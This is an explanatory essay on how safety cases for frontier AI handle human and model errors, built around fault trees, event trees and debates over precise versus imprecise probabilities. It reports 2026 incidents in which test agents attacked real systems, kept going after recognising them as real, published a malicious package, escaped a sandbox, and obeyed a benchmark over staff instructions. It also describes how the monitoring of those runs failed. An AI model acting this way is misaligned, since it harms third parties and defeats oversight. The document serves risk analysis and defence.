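# Human and Model Errors in AI Safety Cases: When to Estimate, Bound or Withhold a Probability

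## What a safety case claims and what a sequence of errors is

A safety case is a document that uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer typically writes one before a major decision, such as whether to license a reactor or release an AI model. A reviewer, ideally from outside the company, examines it, and a board or regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the arguments hold. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer still has to explain why passing those tests means the system is safe enough.

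The statement that the whole safety case is meant to support is the top-level claim. A much shortened case, adapted from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues for an AI model open to the public, fits into four lines:

- Top-level claim: releasing the model does not pose unacceptable risk, where a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths counts as unacceptable.
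- Argument: the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it attempts to.
- Evidence: reports on capability tests, on attacks by outside testers, and on how far later improvements could raise the model's capabilities.
- Scope: anyone with a free online account can use the model, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, and the developer must write a new case once capabilities have grown by a stated margin.

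In a full safety case, the top-level claim splits into sub-claims, which split again until each rests on a piece of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a case whose top-level claim is that releasing a system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two sub-claims are that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

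People and models appear throughout such a case. Engineers set up the capability tests, and the monitoring in the fourth line works only if the assistant flags the right conversations and the staff member reads the flags correctly. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) therefore define the thing to be judged as a "macrosystem" of AI models, ordinary software and humans, including the contractors who review flagged outputs. A mistake by any of them can undermine the top-level claim.

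Safety cases come from the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Regulators stopped prescribing how to build a safe plant and began to set goals, leaving operators to show how they met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident of the late 1980s. Defence, aviation and self-driving car makers also adopted the method. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues applied it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a research programme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety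 frameworks.

This history is weaker support than it may seem. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopted it because it looked sensible and that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying mostly on tests at the time of release, whereas established practice follows a system from its first design to its retirement. This matters for human error because a mistake in an early test can enter the evidence long before anyone drafts the argument.

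### Three things that people call "the probability"

There are three ways to answer how likely a system is to cause harm. One is to give the rate at which a given kind of harm occurs, such as the 1 in 10 million per year above. Another is to give a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly the author of a safety case believes its top-level claim, whether or not frequency data exist. The third is to give a number for how much trust the argument deserves, based on how carefully its authors built and challenged it. Barrett and colleagues compare this third number to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose past predictions of sun were right 95% of the time. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is.

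They write the relation as

P(dss) = f(P(c), P(conf)),

where P(dss) is the overall belief that the deployed system will be safe, P(c) the probability of safety that the claim itself states, and P(conf) the confidence in the argument. They do not specify the function f. One simple way to fill it in is to split the chance of harm according to whether the argument is sound:

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed).

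In an invented example, a safety argument has a 95% chance of being sound. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. The risk from a wrong argument is then 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit in the top-level claim. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which the figure in the claim hardly reflects.

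A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a very strong claim, "no cyber risk", which an argument may support only with low confidence. A weaker claim, that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability, may deserve more confidence. The weather forecaster in their comparison can check against a long record of past days, but nobody has a comparable record of AI safety cases and the catastrophes that did or did not follow, so a figure of 95% for confidence in such an argument is itself a judgement.

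### How a sequence of errors differs from a broken component

A failure path is an ordered series of errors and events, called steps, that ends in harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one from a simulated software company, in which each step was odd but minor and the damage came from how the steps combined. An AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

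The textbook way to calculate the reliability of a chain of parts is to multiply their probabilities of success. If each of t steps succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^t, which is about 37% for 100 steps at p = 0.99. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula for AI models on long tasks and then shows that real models depart from it. Hardware sometimes departs from it too, since one flood can disable two pumps, but with people and models such departures are normal.

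Errors share causes. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells companies that "human failure is not random" and says its likelihood depends on conditions such as time pressure, workload, distraction and the design of controls. Two reviewers on the same understaffed shift work under the same conditions, so the second signature on a test plan adds less protection than the first. Models also tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time on one test set, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The experiment covers one kind of judgement and does not identify the cause, but it is evidence against treating a second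 company's model as an independent check.

People and models also react to what came before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied serious reactor incidents and found that an initial misdiagnosis can lead operators to disbelieve or overlook evidence against it. The first error then weakens the safeguard that should have caught it. In a controlled test, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a simple running sum and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, so it may matter less for current systems than for the ones that showed it most clearly.

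A separate problem is that agents can ignore evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample includes no successful ones, so the figures do not measure how often agents catch their errors in time. They do show that having evidence of an error in the record does not ensure that an agent will act on it.

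A model's behaviour can also change between versions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An error rate measured before such an update describes a system that users no longer have. Clymer and colleagues point out that even without an update, users find new ways around a model's safeguards during deployment, and some systems may go on learning.

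### Slips, misunderstandings and errors of commission

How an error arises affects whether anyone will notice it. A slip is an action that did not go as planned, such as pressing the wrong button. Forgetting a step, which HSE calls a lapse, belongs in the same group. In a misunderstanding, which HSE calls a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was based on a wrong idea of the situation. HSE distinguishes both kinds from violations, in which someone knowingly departs from a procedure, usually to get the job done. A literature review for the NRC divides errors more finely, into failures of noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Ezell and colleagues use a similar list for AI agents (observation, understanding, decision-making and execution) and trace such errors to the system's design and the circumstances of its use.

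A second distinction concerns what the error consists in. An error of omission leaves out a required action. An error of commission is a wrong action taken, often from a misunderstanding. The two distinctions cut across each other, as some invented examples from the testing of an AI model show:

| | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | An engineer forgets to cut the test machine off from the internet | An engineer picks the wrong address from a menu and points the test at a live server |
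| Misunderstanding | A reviewer takes a real alert for part of the exercise and does not pass it on | The model takes a live server for part of the exercise and attacks it |

The lower right cell is the hardest to analyse, for reasons explained in *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018). HRA, or human reliability analysis, is the study of how often and why people err. After a slip, a person still has the right intention and can often correct the error, whereas someone who misreads the situation sees nothing to correct. Wrong actions are also harder to list than missing ones, because a procedure names the steps an operator might omit, but the things an operator might do instead are practically unlimited.

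During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, operators wrongly shut off the high-pressure injection of cooling water, and the core overheated. The industry responded with new procedures, training and hardware, yet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later counted 14 events within 41 months in which staff had inappropriately bypassed or disabled a safety system. Probabilistic risk assessment, which lists failure paths and estimates how often each occurs, has mostly left out such actions when they come after an accident has begun. Of the 17 nuclear organisations that answered a question about these errors in a survey by He and colleagues, only four explicitly modelled the errors and their effects, and six did not consider them at all.

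### Four ways to treat a path

Human error was already hard to quantify in 1999, when an advisory committee of the NRC reviewed a method for finding errors of commission. The committee judged the method's qualitative part to be at an advanced stage, but found that the quantitative part still needed "significant development". HSE lists as a common pitfall of risk assessment giving a precise probability of human failure, usually a very low one, without documented assumptions or data. Clymer and colleagues, in their framework for AI safety cases, make it optional to attach probabilities to the claims.

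Suppose someone writing a safety case must address a path in which a model attacks a live server during a test and the reviewer on duty mistakes the alert for part of the exercise. An estimate gives each step a probability, from data or a documented method, and combines them into a probability for the path. An upper bound is a value that the author argues the true probability does not exceed, without specifying how far below it the true probability lies. An exclusion removes the path from the analysis on the grounds that it cannot occur, which the author might argue because the test machine has no network connection. A qualitative argument keeps the path in the analysis and uses design, process and evidence to support the claim of safety, without stating a probability.

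Depending on the treatment, the reviewer is asked to accept that the data fit the case, that the bound holds, that the path is closed, or that the safeguards suffice even though nobody has quantified them. The evidence for each path determines which of these claims is warranted.

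## Writing down the path from first error to harm

A safety case often starts with a vague worry, such as "the agent might attack something real during a test". Nobody can estimate, bound or exclude it, because it doesn't specify what would have to go wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of a usable scenario: the hazard that starts it, the conditions it needs, the events in between in causal order, the points where a safeguard may succeed or fail, and the harm at the end. The paper also notes that safety cases do not aim to cover all scenarios. Developers therefore have to work through the scenarios separately and use the results in the case.

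### What went wrong in the incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test required a model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, and neither company noticed. Anthropic writes that checking all internet routes beforehand, watching the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

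The models then misread what they found. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company instead and attacked it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

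Early in a run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious package in a public software registry would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, and published the package. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company that the model had no information about. An internal research model also broke into a company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

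The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after it began reviewing 141,006 past runs, and traced them to six runs. The two organisations it could reach had detected nothing.

Anthropic started its review because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models had used a previously unknown weakness to escape and had entered live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all runs in which models used tools. It has since expanded the monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.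 This is a favourable test, since OpenAI built the system after the incident and partly in response to it. A replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the alert.

A third case, which the Press Trust of India dated to 20 September, gives some evidence on that point. A model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet because DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, was misconfigured. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

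### Working backwards from the harm

A fault tree starts from the harm and traces it back to its causes. According to Boeing's *FAULT TREE FOR SAFETY*, the method originated at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962, and engineers applied it to the Minuteman missile. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) credits the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 handbook with setting the standard for the method. NASA had preferred qualitative methods, and its use of fault trees began to grow only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

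The analyst first has to choose the harm, and the wording matters. "The agent attacks the wrong target" would leave out the security company in the Mythos 5 incident, which the model never targeted. A better version is: "During a test run, an AI agent takes data from, or changes, a computer system whose owner has not agreed to take part." The analyst then asks what would have to be true for this to happen, and asks the same about each answer. Where several things must all happen, the tree has an AND gate. Where any one of them is enough, it has an OR gate. A small tree for this harm, drawing on the incidents above, could look like this:

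- **The harm occurs** if all three of the following happen (AND):
  - **The agent can reach an outside system**, for either of two reasons (OR):
    - staff leave a network route open, and the check before the run misses it;
    - the agent gets out through a weakness that nobody knew about.
  - **The agent acts on that system**, for either of two reasons (OR):
    - it takes the system for part of the test;
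    - it recognises that the system is real and carries on.
  - **Nobody stops the run in time**, for any of three reasons (OR):
    - no monitoring covers the run;
    - the monitoring model rates the activity as permitted, and a reviewer dismisses the low-priority alert that results;
    - the alert reaches a reviewer too late.

Choosing one reason under each of the three headings gives a combination of failures sufficient to cause the harm. Engineers call it a minimal cut set if removing any one failure would prevent the harm. This tree has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 such sets, each a candidate failure path. Touzet and colleagues recommend using these sets to decide which paths to quantify and mitigate first. The tree also shows where safeguards are missing. Anthropic ran its tests without the monitoring it uses for released models, so those incidents could happen without a mistake by a monitor or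 reviewer.

### Working forwards from the first error

A fault tree shows which failures combine but little about their order, so analysts use an event tree to trace what happens after a first error. The event tree splits at each safeguard into two branches, one where the safeguard works and one where it fails.

Suppose staff have left a network route open. If the check before the run finds it, they close the route and the path ends. If the check misses it, the run begins, and the agent either stays within the test or acts on a real system. If it acts on a real system, the monitoring model either raises an urgent alert or rates the activity as permitted and raises a low-priority alert. A reviewer may still take the low-priority alert seriously and stop the run, or may dismiss it.

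Working forwards brings out things that are easy to miss when working backwards, such as the branch where the agent stays within the test. No harm occurs on that branch, but the route is still open when the next run begins, so one mistake in the set-up can expose many runs.

Another is time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, for likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI's teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A team that used both periods in full would take an hour. That would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face case, where the breach came more than a day after the escape. It might not have helped much against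 the Mythos 5 package, which was online for only about an hour. An analyst should therefore count a branch that ends in "reviewer responds" as safe only if the response comes before the harm.

Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together, as Touzet and colleagues describe. The event tree sets out the sequence, and a separate fault tree shows why each safeguard in it might fail. The reviewer's fault tree might include a long queue of alerts, an unclear description of the test, or a habit of treating low-priority alerts as noise.

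### Wording the steps so that an observer could check them

Two people reading the same records should be able to agree on whether a step happened. "The test environment was not secure" is too vague, because people can disagree about what counts as secure. A better description is "When the run started, the test machine could connect to an address outside the approved list", which an engineer can check by trying the connection.

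Steps that involve a misunderstanding are harder to word. An observer can see in a network log that an agent attacked an outside system, but has to infer from its written reasoning whether it took the system for part of the test. Anthropic reports that in two of the four Opus 4.7 runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but elsewhere in the same account gives this assumption as the reason in all the runs that continued. Readers could therefore count either two or four misunderstandings, although they would all count four attacks. Recording the action and the apparent reason separately keeps a dispute about the reason from changing the count of actions.

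The following path applies these rules to one of the twelve combinations in the fault tree and is the running example from here on.

| Step | What goes wrong | What an observer would look for | Invented probability per test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff leave a network route open | The test machine can connect to an address outside the approved list | 0.01 |
| B | The pre-run check misses it | The record of the check states that no outside route exists | 0.1 |
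| C | The agent takes a real system for part of the test and acts on it | The network log contains an attack on an outside system, and the agent's written reasoning treats that system as part of the test | 0.05 |
| D | The monitoring model rates this as permitted and raises only a low-priority alert | The alert log has a low-priority entry for the action and no urgent one | 0.1 |
| E | The reviewer dismisses the alert | The reviewer closes the alert and the run continues | 0.1 |

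Harm occurs only if all five steps happen. The example assumes that a reviewer who takes the alert seriously stops the run before the agent has taken or changed any data.

The probabilities are invented and describe no real developer. The value for A means that one run in 100 starts with an open route. Each later value is how often that step goes wrong when the situation arises, so B means that the check misses one open route in ten. Each value covers one step on its own, so combining them also requires judging whether one error makes the next more likely.

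### Which steps an analyst would have listed beforehand

The steps of an incident look obvious afterwards, so it helps to ask which of them an analyst could have written down in advance. The open route would have been the easiest, because misconfigured networks are a familiar problem and Anthropic's prompt contained the assumption that failed. An analyst who went through every statement the test relied on, and asked what would follow if it were false, would have reached "the model has no internet access". The analyst could then have written down the missed check as the next step.

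A developer can also easily find a gap in monitoring in advance by comparing a list of all runs with a list of monitored runs. By September, after the July disclosures, a developer had good reason to list another misconfigured route, and OpenAI had monitoring that caught one.

The models' misreadings would have been harder to foresee. An analyst might well have listed "the agent takes a real system for part of the test", since developers deliberately build realistic details into such tests. An analyst would have been much less likely to predict that a model would treat the current year as evidence of a simulation, or that a fictional company would share its name with a real website. Anyone thinking only about the agent's intended targets could also easily have overlooked harm to a company the agent had never heard of. An analyst could have listed "an unknown weakness" as a category, but by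 definition could not have described the one through which OpenAI's models escaped.

Anthropic concedes that a test range with only fictional scenarios can look low-risk, so an analyst might also have stopped before drawing any tree.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case outside cybersecurity testing. An internal model, built to work alone for long periods, behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat tool, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. An analyst could have listed "the agent receives conflicting instructions" without guessing which two would conflict. OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", paused access and built new tests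 from the failures.

In most of these cases an analyst could have foreseen the kind of error but not its details, which is a reason to word steps by what the agent can reach and do rather than by how it comes to do it. Step C, for example, covers both the model misled by a company name and the one misled by a date. But a step as broad as "the agent misbehaves" would cover everything and give an observer nothing to check.

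### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers will notice the gaps left when authors cannot list everything. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the design and main results.

The researchers gave 93 college students a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, received trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions told them that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. Students who took this into account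 should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw a shortened one.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the short tree | "Other" if the group had fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
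| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "other". They spread the rest over the branches they could see, and the battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also rated starting failures from all causes as less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

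Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. The difference seems somewhat larger in their figures, where the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share, though the groups were small. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested several explanations for the effect, including availability, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come easily to mind.

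The experiments are limited evidence about safety cases. The fully adjusted figures come from the judgements of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The participants also made quick estimates about a familiar machine, whereas a reviewer of a safety case may have weeks to work and a duty to look for gaps. On the other hand, cars that won't start are a long-standing problem, and mechanics see the causes every week. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so it would be optimistic to expect reviewers of AI safety cases to do better than the mechanics did.

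A reviewer's impression that nothing seems to be missing is therefore weak evidence that a tree is complete. A reviewer who sees the author's finished tree first is in the same position as the students with the short tree. It is probably better for the reviewer to draft a tree from the system description and then compare the two. A path that appears in only one tree points to a gap in the other, but agreement does not rule out gaps, since both people may have read about the same incidents.

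The reviewer can also look for the kinds of path that experts have overlooked before. Slovic and colleagues list six, including human error, a single cause that disables several safeguards at once, and people's reactions to the safeguards themselves. Their example of a single cause is a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Their example of a reaction to safeguards is that dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains. In AI testing, staff might read fewer transcripts once they have a monitoring model, which would make step E more likely.

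None of this proves that a list is complete. A total risk calculated from the list covers only the listed paths. A small allowance for "other" based on intuition is likely to be too low, so some analysts add a separate residual term for unlisted causes. The safety case should therefore state how the author searched for paths, who else searched independently, and which events would reopen the list. OpenAI's disclosure in July was such an event for Anthropic, and it led to the discovery of three unnoticed incidents, the earliest three months old.

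## Deciding whether a step can be given a probability

The probabilities in the running example are invented. A developer who wanted real ones would find that people disagree about whether every step can be given one. Some argue that every step can, because a probability is only a measure of how strongly someone believes something, and people can hold beliefs about anything. Others argue that nobody knows enough to give a precise probability for something like step C, in which an agent mistakes a real system for part of the test and attacks it.

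### The case for giving every step a number

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied such beliefs to bets. Suppose a bet pays $90 if the reviewer dismisses the alert (step E) and loses $10 otherwise. Someone whose probability for dismissal is 0.1 would be equally willing to take either side of the bet. Someone who prefers to bet on dismissal at those odds thinks its probability is higher than 0.1. Adjusting the odds until the person has no preference reveals their probability.

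Bets also give a reason for the numbers to obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone assigns 0.1 to the reviewer dismissing the alert and 0.8 to the reviewer not dismissing it, although one of the two must happen. They should then accept $10 and $80 as fair prices for tickets that pay $100 on those outcomes. If they sell both tickets, they collect $90 and have to pay out $100 whatever the reviewer does. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The argument shows that the numbers must be consistent with each other, but not that they are accurate. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 avoid the guaranteed loss, and so do 0.6 and 0.4.

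Another argument for stating a probability is that the developer must decide whether to proceed even without one. Suppose a test run is worth $2,000 to the developer and an attack on an outside system would cost $2 million. Going ahead pays on average only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who says that nobody can estimate the chance, and then starts the run, has acted as though it were below that figure. Stating this assumption would at least let a reviewer dispute it.

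The decision implies only a limit on the developer's estimate of the odds, and both 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million are within that limit. The developer may also have acted out of habit or commercial pressure, without any belief about the odds.

Some combinations of choices do not fit any single probability. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. They seem to prefer known odds to unknown ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust but far from universal, and mentions a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage.

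People who model risks in practice argue for numbers more because they are useful. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, give four reasons to quantify at least some AI risks. Decision-makers can use numbers to rank scenarios and weigh them against benefits. They can also see at which step AI adds most to the danger, and therefore where a safeguard is most urgent. Analysts can break the numbers into parts, check them against later incidents and experiments, and see where more research would help. They can also give a confidence level for each estimate, which helps most when uncertainty is high.

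Where data are missing, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert judgement. The organisers recruit experts from varied backgrounds, train them to give well-calibrated probabilities, and follow a formal procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. Analysts can record each answer as a spread of values and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every step and calculates the result, thousands of times over. Simulation adds no data, although the paper presents it as a way to compensate for scarce data. If the experts guessed the spread for step C, the simulation's result depends on that guess.

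The paper warns of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise, and it does not claim that quantitative methods are more accurate than qualitative ones. Its reasons therefore support trying to quantify a step, but whoever writes the safety case must still show that the resulting number should be included.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further and argue that developers should put a number on their uncertainty even if it is a guess, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by a route that nobody has anticipated. They reason that a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or a 0.2% chance. They write in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that extinction-level disasters from frontier AI research are very likely. They reviewed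 the published safety frameworks of five AI companies, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. In their view, a company that leaves a risk out of its framework is in effect treating that risk as low enough to ignore.

That is a good reason if the expert can tell those three apart. An expert who would as readily have said 0.2% as 20% has only told the reader "we do not know", but a number is easier to mistake for a finding. Collman and colleagues partly allow for this elsewhere by accepting an upper bound instead of an estimate, as long as the company explains how it arrived at the bound.

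### What a single number leaves out

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be biased either way. A person who has to give a single probability of heads will probably say 0.5 for both. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the weight of evidence, meaning how much there is, from its balance, meaning which way it points. The evidence has the same balance for both coins, but it has much more weight for the first.

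The same thing can happen in a safety case. In the running example, steps D and E both have a probability of 0.1. If D's figure came from 1,000 trials of the monitoring model and E's from a manager's hunch, the table would look the same.

Joyce argues that when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the proper response is to keep every probability that the evidence does not exclude, rather than assign a precise one. These probabilities would all lie close to 0.5 for the tested coin, but could run from 0 to 1 for the untested one. Joyce thinks of the set as a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion that is compatible with the evidence. In his view, the imprecision comes from the evidence rather than from human limitations, so even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power should refrain from assigning a precise probability.

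The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such ranges. The lowest value in the range is the lower probability and the highest is the upper probability. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. If the ticket returned $100 instead, someone who puts step C between 0.01 and 0.4 would buy it for up to $1, sell it for $40 or more, and do neither at prices in between. A person with a single probability has no such gap, because at any price they must regard either buying or selling as acceptable.

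The gap gives a rough measure of how far the evidence is silent:

silence = 1 − (lower probability that the step happens + lower probability that it does not).

If C has a lower probability of 0.01 and an upper probability of 0.4, the lower probability that C does not happen is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The silence is 1 − (0.01 + 0.6) = 0.39. With a single probability, the silence is always zero, as if the evidence always settled the matter. The measure is only rough because a wide range can also come from plentiful but conflicting evidence, such as two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other.

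Bayesians reply to the two-coin example that a probability based on a lot of evidence changes little when more arrives, a property philosophers call resilience. Suppose someone starts out considering every possible bias equally likely, and then sees the next toss of each coin land heads. Their probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 for the untested coin, but only to about 0.505 for the tested one. An author who prefers single numbers can therefore convey the weight of evidence by stating how far the next few observations would shift the estimate. A reviewer may find this nearly as informative as a range.

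Ranges have problems too. Someone has to choose the ends, and defending 0.4 rather than 0.5 may be as hard as defending a single figure. A range from 0 to 1 has a worse problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, the range never narrows, because it includes 0 and 1, which no evidence can change. A developer who claims to know nothing about a step, and so gives it this range, would learn nothing from testing it. Evidence can move a narrower range. Suppose the chance that a model often misreads its tests is between 10% and 90%, and the developer then obtains a result that is 20 times likelier if the model rarely does so. The range falls to between about 0.6% and 31%. Walley accepted that nothing can be learned from complete ignorance and recommended starting with a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1.

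### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to ranges is that they can lead a person to turn down free money. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who knows they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. One bet loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not. The other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever the weather. The person cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather between the offers.

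If the probability of rain is p, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars for the bet against rain and 25p − 10 dollars for the bet on rain.

| Probability of rain | Expected gain from betting against rain | Expected gain from betting on rain | Gain from accepting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | $10.00 | $5 |

The bet against rain is attractive if the probability of rain is below 60%, and the bet on rain is attractive if it is above 40%, so at least one bet is attractive at any single probability. But suppose the person's probability is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Each bet is attractive at some values in the range and not at others, so it seems reasonable to decline each one. The person may then decline both and miss the $5 that taking both would have guaranteed.

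Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects each. The person could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, but they would then have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is odd if the evidence is too vague to fix a probability. The person could become more confident of rain after declining to bet against it, but declining a bet is not evidence about the weather. They could also plan to accept the bet on rain if they decline the other. After declining, however, someone who cares only about money has no reason to follow the plan, because the remaining bet offers exactly what it would have offered on its own.

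Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule for probability ranges that Elga had wrongly dismissed, which is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. Someone following this rule considers the second bet before deciding on the first. If they accept the bet against rain, they will then accept the bet on rain, because this turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. If they decline the bet against rain, they will also decline the bet on rain, whose worst expected result is a loss of $7.50, and finish with nothing. They therefore accept both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the rule escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which would make it an awkward rule for deciding which safety tests to run.

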